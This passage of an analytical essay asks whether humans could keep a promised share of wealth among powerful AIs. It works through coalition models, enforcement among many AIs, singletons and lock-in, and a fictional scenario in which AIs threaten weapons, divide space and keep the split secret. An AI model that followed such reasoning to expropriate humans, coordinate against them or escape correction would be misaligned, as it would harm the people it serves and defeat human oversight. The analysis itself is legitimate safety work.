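Humans can't save themselves by finding allies. Together with the AIs that have 3 and 4, they would hold 7.01 units and could eliminate the AI with 5. But the AI with 4 would then have more than half of what remained and would eliminate both its partners. If humans allied with either of the other pairs, the AI with 5 would end up in control. So the three AIs are the only coalition short of the whole group that meets both of the paper's conditions, and they survive. In the model they also want to eliminate humans, because each survivor's payoff depends on its share of the remaining power. Eliminating humans raises the share of the AI with 3 from 24.98 to 25 percent.

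The result depends on humans being very weak. If humans had a power of 2, they could ally with the AIs that have 3 and 4. None of the three would hold more than half of their combined power of 9, and no pair among them would be self-enforcing. They would eliminate the AI with 5, since a smaller total gives each survivor a larger share. Humans would need a power of at least 1, a thirteenth of the total, to make such an alliance possible.

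The model assumes that an AI loses almost nothing by eliminating someone. If the AI with 3 lost more than the 0.02 percentage points it stood to gain, it would prefer to leave humans alone, but not because of precedent. Everyone in the model also knows exactly how strong everyone else is, so nobody learns anything from watching an elimination. Assadi's argument applies only if AIs are less certain about one another. Still, the example shows that AIs can have strong reasons to protect one another that don't extend to humans.

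Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin (2017), in *Political Economy of Redistribution*, reach a similar result for property. Four players own 1, 2, 3 and 4 units of wealth, and a fifth owns nothing but makes all the proposals and can veto any change. A change needs three votes out of five. The fifth player would like to take everything from the owners of 3 and 4. The owners of 1 and 2 would lose nothing at first, but the fifth player could then buy the votes of the two players who had lost everything and take the wealth of the owners of 1 and 2 as well. So the owners of 1 and 2 vote to protect the richer two, for the same reason that Assadi gives.

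But they don't protect everyone. Wealth stops moving only when three of the four ordinary players own equal amounts and the other owns nothing, for instance 3, 3, 3 and 0, with 1 for the fifth player. Three players are enough to block any proposal, so a fourth wouldn't make them safer. The player left with nothing had the same vote as anyone else, while humans under the sample settlement would have no vote.

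Extra safeguards can weaken protection. If a change needs four votes instead of three, two players can block it, and they let the fifth player rob the one they no longer need. If one of the three protected players gets a veto of its own, it no longer needs the other two. It can then join the fifth player in taking 2 units from each of them, while the player who had nothing gets 1 unit for its vote. Diermeier and colleagues find that adding a veto or raising the required majority almost always sets off a wave of redistribution. An agreement that made one AI invulnerable so that it could guard the human share might therefore remove that AI's reason to care about precedents.

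### Total seizure and partial taking

The precedent argument is strong against an open seizure of everything humans own, if it would alarm other AIs at all. When the human share is worth a millionth of the AIs' wealth, they lose by taking it if the resulting fear lowers the value of their own property by more than a millionth. An AI that acted alone would keep the whole gain and bear only part of that loss, so the others might still have to punish it.

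The argument is weaker for small takings. A thousandth of that share is worth a billionth of the AIs' wealth. Owners put up with small losses all the time, so alarm probably shrinks faster than the amount taken. If Congress imposed a special tax on Arctic oil, Alaskans would lose money, but very few homeowners in Ohio would fear for their houses. Assadi's own explanation of why nobody robs Alaska refers to "total expropriation".

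The comparison with retirees also suggests that a group's share can be cut without threatening property in general. Hanson concedes that crime, fraud, taxation and hyperinflation sometimes reduce the value of what retirees were promised, even in rich countries with strong contract law. Dwarkesh Patel notes that Americans with six-figure salaries give up roughly 20 percent of their income to support the old, because paying is easier than becoming an outlaw or emigrating. But in 1983 Congress decided to raise the age for a full Social Security pension from 65 to 67, in small steps over several decades. Millions of people will receive less as a result, and hardly anyone saw the change as a threat to private property. One of Patel's readers expects AIs to respond similarly to a tax for humans, by going to court over which humans they have to support.

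Assadi accepts much of this. He called Jefferson's partial taking of Indian land economically rational, and he told AXRP that wars and revolutions will continue and that some people will lose their property in them. He puts the chance of human extinction, enslavement or something similar at about 5 to 10 percent if AIs have property rights, and perhaps twice that if they don't. These figures exclude a future in which humans survive with a tenth of what they were promised.

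Even far-sighted AIs might not object to the first slice taken from the human share. In the voting model, the owners of 1 and 2 objected to the first taking because they could see that they were next in line. When AIs slice up the human share, the next slice also comes from humans, and a thousand slices could be taken this way before anyone took anything from an AI.

A better answer is that humans could serve as a test of honesty. An AI that keeps paying tribute to people who can't retaliate gives other AIs some reason to trust it when they can't check its behavior, whereas keeping promises to partners who can retaliate proves little about its character. If AIs can't read one another's minds, as Assadi expects, this evidence could be worth far more than a millionth of an AI's income. An AI would then lose a lot by even a small theft, provided that other AIs found out and agreed that it was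 theft. The test wouldn't protect humans from late payments that everyone excuses or a definition of income that everyone has accepted.

The precedent argument would not protect humans from some takings, however large, because humans need things that AIs don't. A reader of *Chalmers Reply #2* imagined 100 trillion AIs voting to remove oxygen from the atmosphere because it rusts metal and feeds fires. The AIs would subsidize oxygen for everyone alive who needed it and charge anyone born later the market price. The ten billion humans would have 0.01 percent of the vote. Every title deed would remain valid, and no AI would have reason to fear the same treatment, since AIs don't need oxygen.

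So the argument covers encroachment only where an AI could suffer under the same rule, though such cases are more common than the oxygen example suggests. AIs that depend on collecting sunlight will want strict rules against shading one another's collectors. If Earth's claim to its light rested on those rules, an AI that shaded the planet even a little would be testing a limit that the owners of all the other collectors relied on. Shares in AI companies would have similar protection if AIs held the same class of shares as humans, because a company couldn't withhold the humans' dividends without also withholding the AIs'. Breathable air and a livable climate have no equivalent among the things AIs are likely to own, so humans would need some other protection for them.

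## Whether many AIs or one makes erosion more likely

A single AI without rivals need not worry that taking from humans would set a precedent, because nobody could ever use that precedent against it. It also faces no competition from AIs that give humans less. Adding AIs therefore creates some dangers for the human share and removes others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (Beren Millidge, 2026) describes three possible arrangements: one AI that controls everything, an oligopoly of a few AIs in rough balance, and a "fully diluted" world in which countless AIs trade and compete.

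### The number of possible takers

As an illustration on AXRP, Daniel Filan gave each AI a 0.5 percent chance of seizing human property. If the AIs acted independently, the chance that at least one did so would be 5 percent with ten AIs, 39 percent with a hundred, and 99 percent with a thousand (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰).

Having many AIs makes it more likely that at least one defaults, but it makes a large loss less likely if an AI can only withhold its own tribute. Suppose each AI has an independent 0.5 percent chance of defaulting. If one AI owes all the tribute, humans have a 0.5 percent chance of losing all of it. If a thousand AIs each owe a thousandth, at least one almost certainly defaults, but the average loss is still 0.5 percent, and humans would rarely lose more than 1 percent.

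A territory is less safe, because one AI could ruin it for everybody by, for example, dismantling Earth, no matter how many others would have left the planet alone. Raymond Arnold relies on a similar point in *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades*, where a single "grabby" line of AIs is enough to start a scramble for resources.

The first taking could also set off others, as Filan feared. Suppose each taking raises every other AI's chance of taking by 1.5 percentage points. Among ten AIs, the first taking prompts 0.135 more on average (9 × 0.015), so usually no other AI follows. Among a hundred, it prompts about 1.5 more, and each of those can prompt others. More often than not, takings would then spread to over half the AIs.

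A group of a hundred AIs could be unstable even if ten AIs with the same dispositions would be stable. This assumes that one taking influences each AI as much in a large group as in a small one. But a single defaulter among a thousand might attract little attention, which would make large groups less fragile than this example suggests.

### Copies and near-copies

Filan's example also depends on the AIs acting independently, but AIs that share a design or training data wouldn't act independently. If a hundred exact copies faced the same situation, they would probably all do the same thing. There would then be a 0.5 percent chance that all hundred would take from humans and a 99.5 percent chance that none would.

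AIs with similar training fall somewhere in between. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a common training method has a flaw, and that each AI has a 10 percent chance of taking from humans if the flaw exists and no chance otherwise. Each AI's overall chance is still 0.5 percent, but the chance that at least one of a hundred takes something is 5 percent, compared with 39 percent if the AIs were independent. If the flaw does exist, though, about ten AIs take at once, and the other ninety would be poor at policing them because they have the same flaw.

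Similarity among the AIs therefore makes takings rarer but harder to stop. The number of AIs can also be misleading, because a million copies of one model may behave much like a single AI.

AIs might also become more alike over time. Millidge suggests that they could exchange parts of their minds, such as weights (the numbers that training adjusts), much as bacteria exchange genes. A habit of underpaying humans could then spread between existing AIs, even before the AIs that underpay had outgrown the rest. A safeguard could spread the same way, if AIs wanted it.

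### Who would pay for enforcement

Millidge gives a reason to share Assadi's hope that AIs would police one another. Criminals and sociopaths are a sizeable minority, yet they don't dominate societies where most people cooperate. A well-behaved majority of AIs could likewise contain a rogue and eventually shut it down, if attacking is no easier than defending. But if attacking is much easier, one rogue could do immense damage before anybody stopped it.

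Even when AIs could stop a taker, each might leave the job to the others. Enforcement is a public good, meaning that it benefits every AI whether or not that AI helps. Suppose a secure precedent is worth 100 units of resources to all the AIs together, and stopping a taker uses 5. With ten equal AIs, each gains 10 from the precedent, so any one of them would stop the taker alone if no other did. With more than twenty, each gains less than 5, so none would act alone. With fifty, for example, each gains only 2.

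With fewer than twenty AIs, each would still rather another one act. Suppose one of ten AIs takes from humans and the other nine can't communicate. In the equilibrium where all nine behave alike, each chooses at random whether to act and give up 5 or hold back and risk losing 10. The odds must leave each AI indifferent between the two, which requires a 50 percent chance that the other eight all hold back. The chance that all nine hold back is then 46 percent (0.5 raised to the power 9/8).

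Combining this with Filan's 0.5 percent gives the following results, if the AIs are independent and no taking leads to another.

| Number of equal AIs | Chance that at least one takes | Chance that nobody stops a taker | Chance of an unopposed taking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 percent | 100 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 3 | 1.5 percent | 2 percent | 0.03 percent |
| 5 | 2.5 percent | 16 percent | 0.4 percent |
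| 10 | 5 percent | 46 percent | 2 percent |
| 50 | 22 percent | 100 percent | 22 percent |
| 1,000 | 99 percent | 100 percent | 99 percent |

In this example, humans are safest with about three AIs, and they are safer with one AI than with ten. The comparison probably makes the single AI look safer than it would be. Each AI's chance of taking is presumably as low as 0.5 percent partly because the other AIs deter it, and a single AI would not face that deterrent.

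The table's results for large groups are also too pessimistic, because AIs could communicate and share the burden. If fifty AIs split it equally, each contributes 0.1 and gains 2. Any one of them could stop contributing and still benefit, but a treaty doesn't need all fifty. Three AIs could contribute 1.67 each, gain 2 each, and agree to end the arrangement if any of them left. Each would then have a reason to stay, because if one left, the other two would have to contribute 2.50 each for a gain of 2 and would give up. The other forty-seven AIs would contribute nothing. With a thousand AIs, such a treaty would need 51 members.

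Another way to make AIs contribute is to protect only those that pay. This would work well among AIs but be bad for humans. If only paying members are protected, a theft from a non-member no longer threatens the members, so they lose their reason to care what happens to human property. To be protected, humans would have to buy membership out of their own share, at whatever price the AIs set.

Unequal power can make enforcement easier. If one AI owns 40 percent of everything, a secure precedent is worth 40 to it, and it would pay the 5 alone even if a thousand small AIs contributed nothing. So a world with many AIs can still have a willing guarantor if one of them is large enough. That AI would also be the hardest to stop if it took something itself.

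All of this assumes that a taking puts the whole precedent at risk. If AIs think that a small taking threatens only a fiftieth of the precedent's value, stopping it is worth 2 to all of them together. They would then lose by enforcing even if every AI contributed its fair share, so a treaty could solve the problem of small takings only if it made them much easier to stop.

### A few AIs of equal strength

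Three or four AIs could watch one another closely. If a payment went missing, each would have only two or three suspects, and each would own enough to make enforcement worthwhile. Competition would hardly favor AIs that didn't pay, because a tribute of one millionth barely affects growth.

The greater danger with only a few AIs is that they would agree with one another. They could renegotiate the human share in one conversation, whereas a thousand AIs would have trouble sticking to such a plan. The coalition example gives a reason to expect such an agreement, because its three AIs had to protect one another but could eliminate humans without risk to themselves. Each AI's decision also matters more when there are few of them. If one of three equal payers stops paying, a third of the tribute disappears at once.

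*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes a bargain of this sort. Three AIs have reached a standoff. Agent-4 and Deep-2 threaten to use conventional and biological weapons but would rather settle. They care little about Earth and will let the third AI, Elara-3, do as it likes there in return for most of the rest of the universe. Deep-2 gets 50 percent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 manages the remaining 25 percent for the United States and its allies.

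The side that represented humans would probably have won a war, but it accepted a quarter. Elara-3 disliked the death and destruction a war would bring and preferred a guaranteed quarter to a gamble on everything. Its opponents knew this and asked for more than their strength justified.

An AI that cares about humans may be easier to threaten than one that doesn't, because its rivals can hold humans hostage. They could repeat the threat, each time demanding slightly less than the AI would lose in a war. The scenario is fictional, so it isn't evidence that AIs would behave this way, but the bargaining logic is plausible. Humans would want a guarantor that cared about them and was known for refusing to give in to threats.

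A balance between a few AIs might also not last. Suppose three AIs start out with equal wealth, and one grows at 10 percent a year while the others grow at 9. After 76 years, the first owns as much as the other two together. If the other two couldn't slow it down before then, they might soon have to accept whatever it wanted. An oligopoly could give way to a single dominant AI without anyone starting a war or breaking a promise.

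### One dominant AI

Nick Bostrom calls the last arrangement a *singleton*. In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), he defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, and it effectively controls the major features of its domain, including taxation and who gets which territory. It could be a world government or a superintelligent machine.

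A singleton removes several routes to erosion. No rival can take Earth's sunlight, no AI outside its control can outgrow it by refusing to give humans a share, and it doesn't have to race anyone to the stars. Bostrom points out that a singleton could deliberately change which traits succeed among the agents it contains. For instance, it could reward agents for supporting humans, and selection would then favor agents that give humans a share.

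A singleton, or single dominant AI, may contain many agents with goals of their own, and some might keep a little of what they were supposed to pass on to humans. The dominant AI would face no free-rider problem in enforcement, since it would pay the full 5 and receive the full benefit. But it would have no precedent to protect, so the 100 in the earlier example would no longer apply. It would stop its agents from skimming only if it wanted humans to keep their share.

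Assadi accepts that the case for AI property rights fails if one AI can kill everyone by itself and then build everything it needs, because that AI would have nobody to coordinate with and no practical reason to respect ownership. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance of the kind of runaway software self-improvement that might produce such an AI. On AXRP he extends the worry to a well-coordinated society of AIs that rapidly surpasses the rest of the world economy. Millidge similarly writes that under a single dominant AI, people would own things only as long as it chose to let them.

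An AI like this wouldn't need to take the human share in small pieces, because it could take everything openly. If the share eroded slowly under its rule, the cause would more likely be a change in the AI's thinking. It might come to believe that humans would be just as happy with less, or design a successor that understood the promise slightly differently.

Such changes would affect humans differently under one AI than under many. In the earlier example of drift, about half of all lines of AIs stop paying within 6,900 generations, so with many AIs, humans would see the tribute shrink gradually. With one AI, there would be a 50 percent chance that the tribute had vanished by then, possibly without warning. But an AI without rivals could replace itself less often. If it did so only once in a thousand years, after centuries of testing, 6,900 generations would last nearly seven million years.

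If a singleton went wrong, humans would have nobody to appeal to. Bostrom points out that when a single country adopts ruinous policies, the damage is limited because other countries may overtake it or intervene, its people may leave, and more successful societies may inspire reform. None of these checks would work against a bad singleton. A good one might reduce the danger by keeping a variety of societies inside it, but it would have to choose to do so.

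Millidge also argues that with many AIs, developers can study the failures of the first and improve the next, whereas developers who expect a singleton have only one chance to get its goals right. Millidge's example is that researchers in 2015 could not have worked out how to align GPT-4 without seeing it or anything like it, but after a few years of trial and error with earlier models they had techniques that worked reasonably well. This advantage is greatest while humans still build the AIs. Once AIs design their successors, those AIs would have to want humans to benefit from what they learned.

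### A promise that cannot change

A singleton could make the human share permanent. *What is lock in* gives the physicist Jess Riedel's definition, under which the values of a singleton based on artificial general intelligence (AGI) are locked in if they don't change over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and lock-in* that AGI would make such permanence technologically feasible. It could preserve detailed descriptions of goals perfectly, and institutions built from AGI could then pursue them competently for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

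Preserving the description is the easier part. If an AI keeps three copies of a text and each has a one in a million chance of containing an error at a given point, the chance that two or more are wrong there is about three in a trillion. The AI can compare the copies and fix any differences long before errors build up.

Applying the description is harder than preserving it, because new situations will raise questions that nobody considered when it was written. Even if the AI perfectly preserved a promise of "sunlight", it would still have to decide whether infrared counts. It could ask stored copies of its earlier self, whose understanding wouldn't have drifted. That would protect humans from convenient reinterpretations, but would also preserve any mistake in the original understanding.

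Finnveden and colleagues write that AGI could preserve a wide variety of goals, so lock-in would make a bad settlement as durable as a good one. Humans would be choosing between one large risk at the start with a single AI and smaller, continuing risks with several. Suppose a single AI has a 70 percent chance of wanting to uphold the human share, and would then uphold it forever. Suppose also that a world of several AIs upholds the share at first but has a 1 percent chance of losing it each century. Humans would be more likely to still have their share with several AIs for about the first 3,500 years, and with the single AI after that (0.99³⁵ ≈ 0.7).

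If AIs live through a thousand years of their own time in each calendar year, and the risk depends on their time, those 3,500 years could pass in three and a half calendar years. But the risk might also fall as institutions mature. If it were 1 percent in the first century and halved every century after that, the total would never exceed 2 percent, and several AIs would always remain safer than one. The comparison depends heavily on whether the risk in a world of several AIs keeps falling or settles at a fixed level, and nobody knows which to expect.

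### Federations and treaty enforcers

Several AIs could try to combine the advantages of both arrangements by creating a common enforcer. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent singleton that people barely notice because it enforces only a few background conditions, such as security, and otherwise leaves everyone alone. Such an enforcer could protect the human share as one of those conditions.

The enforcer would have to be strong, but perhaps not stronger than everyone else together. Suppose a federation has ten members with 10 units of power each. An enforcer with 15 units could stop one member, but two acting together would overpower it. With 60 units, it could defeat any five members, but all ten together could defeat it. With more than 100, it could defeat all ten together, so it would be a single dominant AI.

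An enforcer with 60 units looks like a good compromise, at least for the members. If it started stealing from them, they could unite against it, but they would have much less reason to do so if it neglected humans instead. They might even reward it, since their tribute would fall. Humans would be better protected if the enforcer relied on the same rule to defend both the human share and the members' property.

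In the AI Futures Project scenario, the three AIs design a new AI, Consensus-1, to enforce their deal, which requires it to run on most of the world's AI chips. The AIs arrange for factories to make chips that can run nothing else, which they expect to take almost a year. For the first few months, the signatories of an arms control treaty shut down about 90 percent of the world's AI computing power and rely on physical inspections. They start bringing data centers back online in the spring, once the first new chips are ready. The treaty is public, but the AIs and a few senior American officials keep the division of space secret.

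An enforcer that occupies most of the world's chips is nearly a singleton itself. Even if its makers gave it narrow goals, nobody may be strong enough to correct a flaw in those goals, or a back door of the kind Assadi describes. The months before the enforcer is fully in place could also be dangerous for humans, because each AI still has reason to prepare for the deal to collapse.

The makers would also have to set rules for amending the treaty. If the enforcer obeys any unanimous instruction, the AIs can agree to abolish the human share, and it will help them do it. A human veto would prevent this, but people would need to understand every amendment well enough to know whether to veto it. The makers could instead build an enforcer that refuses any cut to the human share, even if they all ask for one. AIs that cared a little about humans might accept this, since they would give up so little.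 But they might hesitate to build something too powerful for them ever to overrule.

A world might even have a singleton without a central enforcer. Bostrom describes a moral code whose followers give preferential treatment to others who follow it. Once enough agents have adopted the code, the rest may gain by joining. If the code required AIs to pay humans, an AI that stopped paying would lose its trading partners, and that loss would be greater than what it saved. But a code under which only AIs can own property would be just as stable and somewhat cheaper to follow. Which code spread might depend on which one the first powerful AIs happened to adopt.

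### When each arrangement is safer

Several AIs protect humans best if they come from different designs, if defending is easier than attacking, and if at least one owns enough to pay for enforcement by itself. It also helps if humans hold the same kinds of property as AIs. A single AI is safer if somebody can confirm, before it becomes dominant, that its goals clearly include the human share. It also becomes safer relative to many AIs if attacking is so easy that any one of a thousand could destroy Earth before the others reacted.

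A reader of Arnold's essay noted that if AIs could make a region of space impossible to capture, those that lost the competition would miss out on the rest of the universe but would survive. This would remove much of the danger that having many AIs poses to humans, provided one of them was willing to defend Earth indefinitely, but it wouldn't protect humans from that AI.

Arnold doubts that many AIs would remain safe without some permanent safeguard. It would have to remain stronger than any group that tried to take everything, and have good enough judgment not to suppress harmless changes. Arnold recalls Robin Hanson objecting that this is an absurd amount of power, and that many attempts to create it would lead to stagnation. Arnold agrees that this makes the problem hard, but has seen no convincing way to avoid it. A reader of the essay thought a benevolent singleton was just as likely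 to fail horribly, and asked how anyone could guarantee a bargain after permanently giving away all their power.

Starting with several AIs may also be easier to reverse than starting with one. Several AIs could later merge or appoint a common enforcer, but Bostrom notes that a singleton might be permanently stable if it could prevent challengers from ever appearing. This is a reason to begin with several AIs and postpone anything irreversible until people know more about what AIs want. But if Arnold is right that safeguards must come early, waiting is risky, because the AIs that still care about humans might no longer be strong enough to build them.
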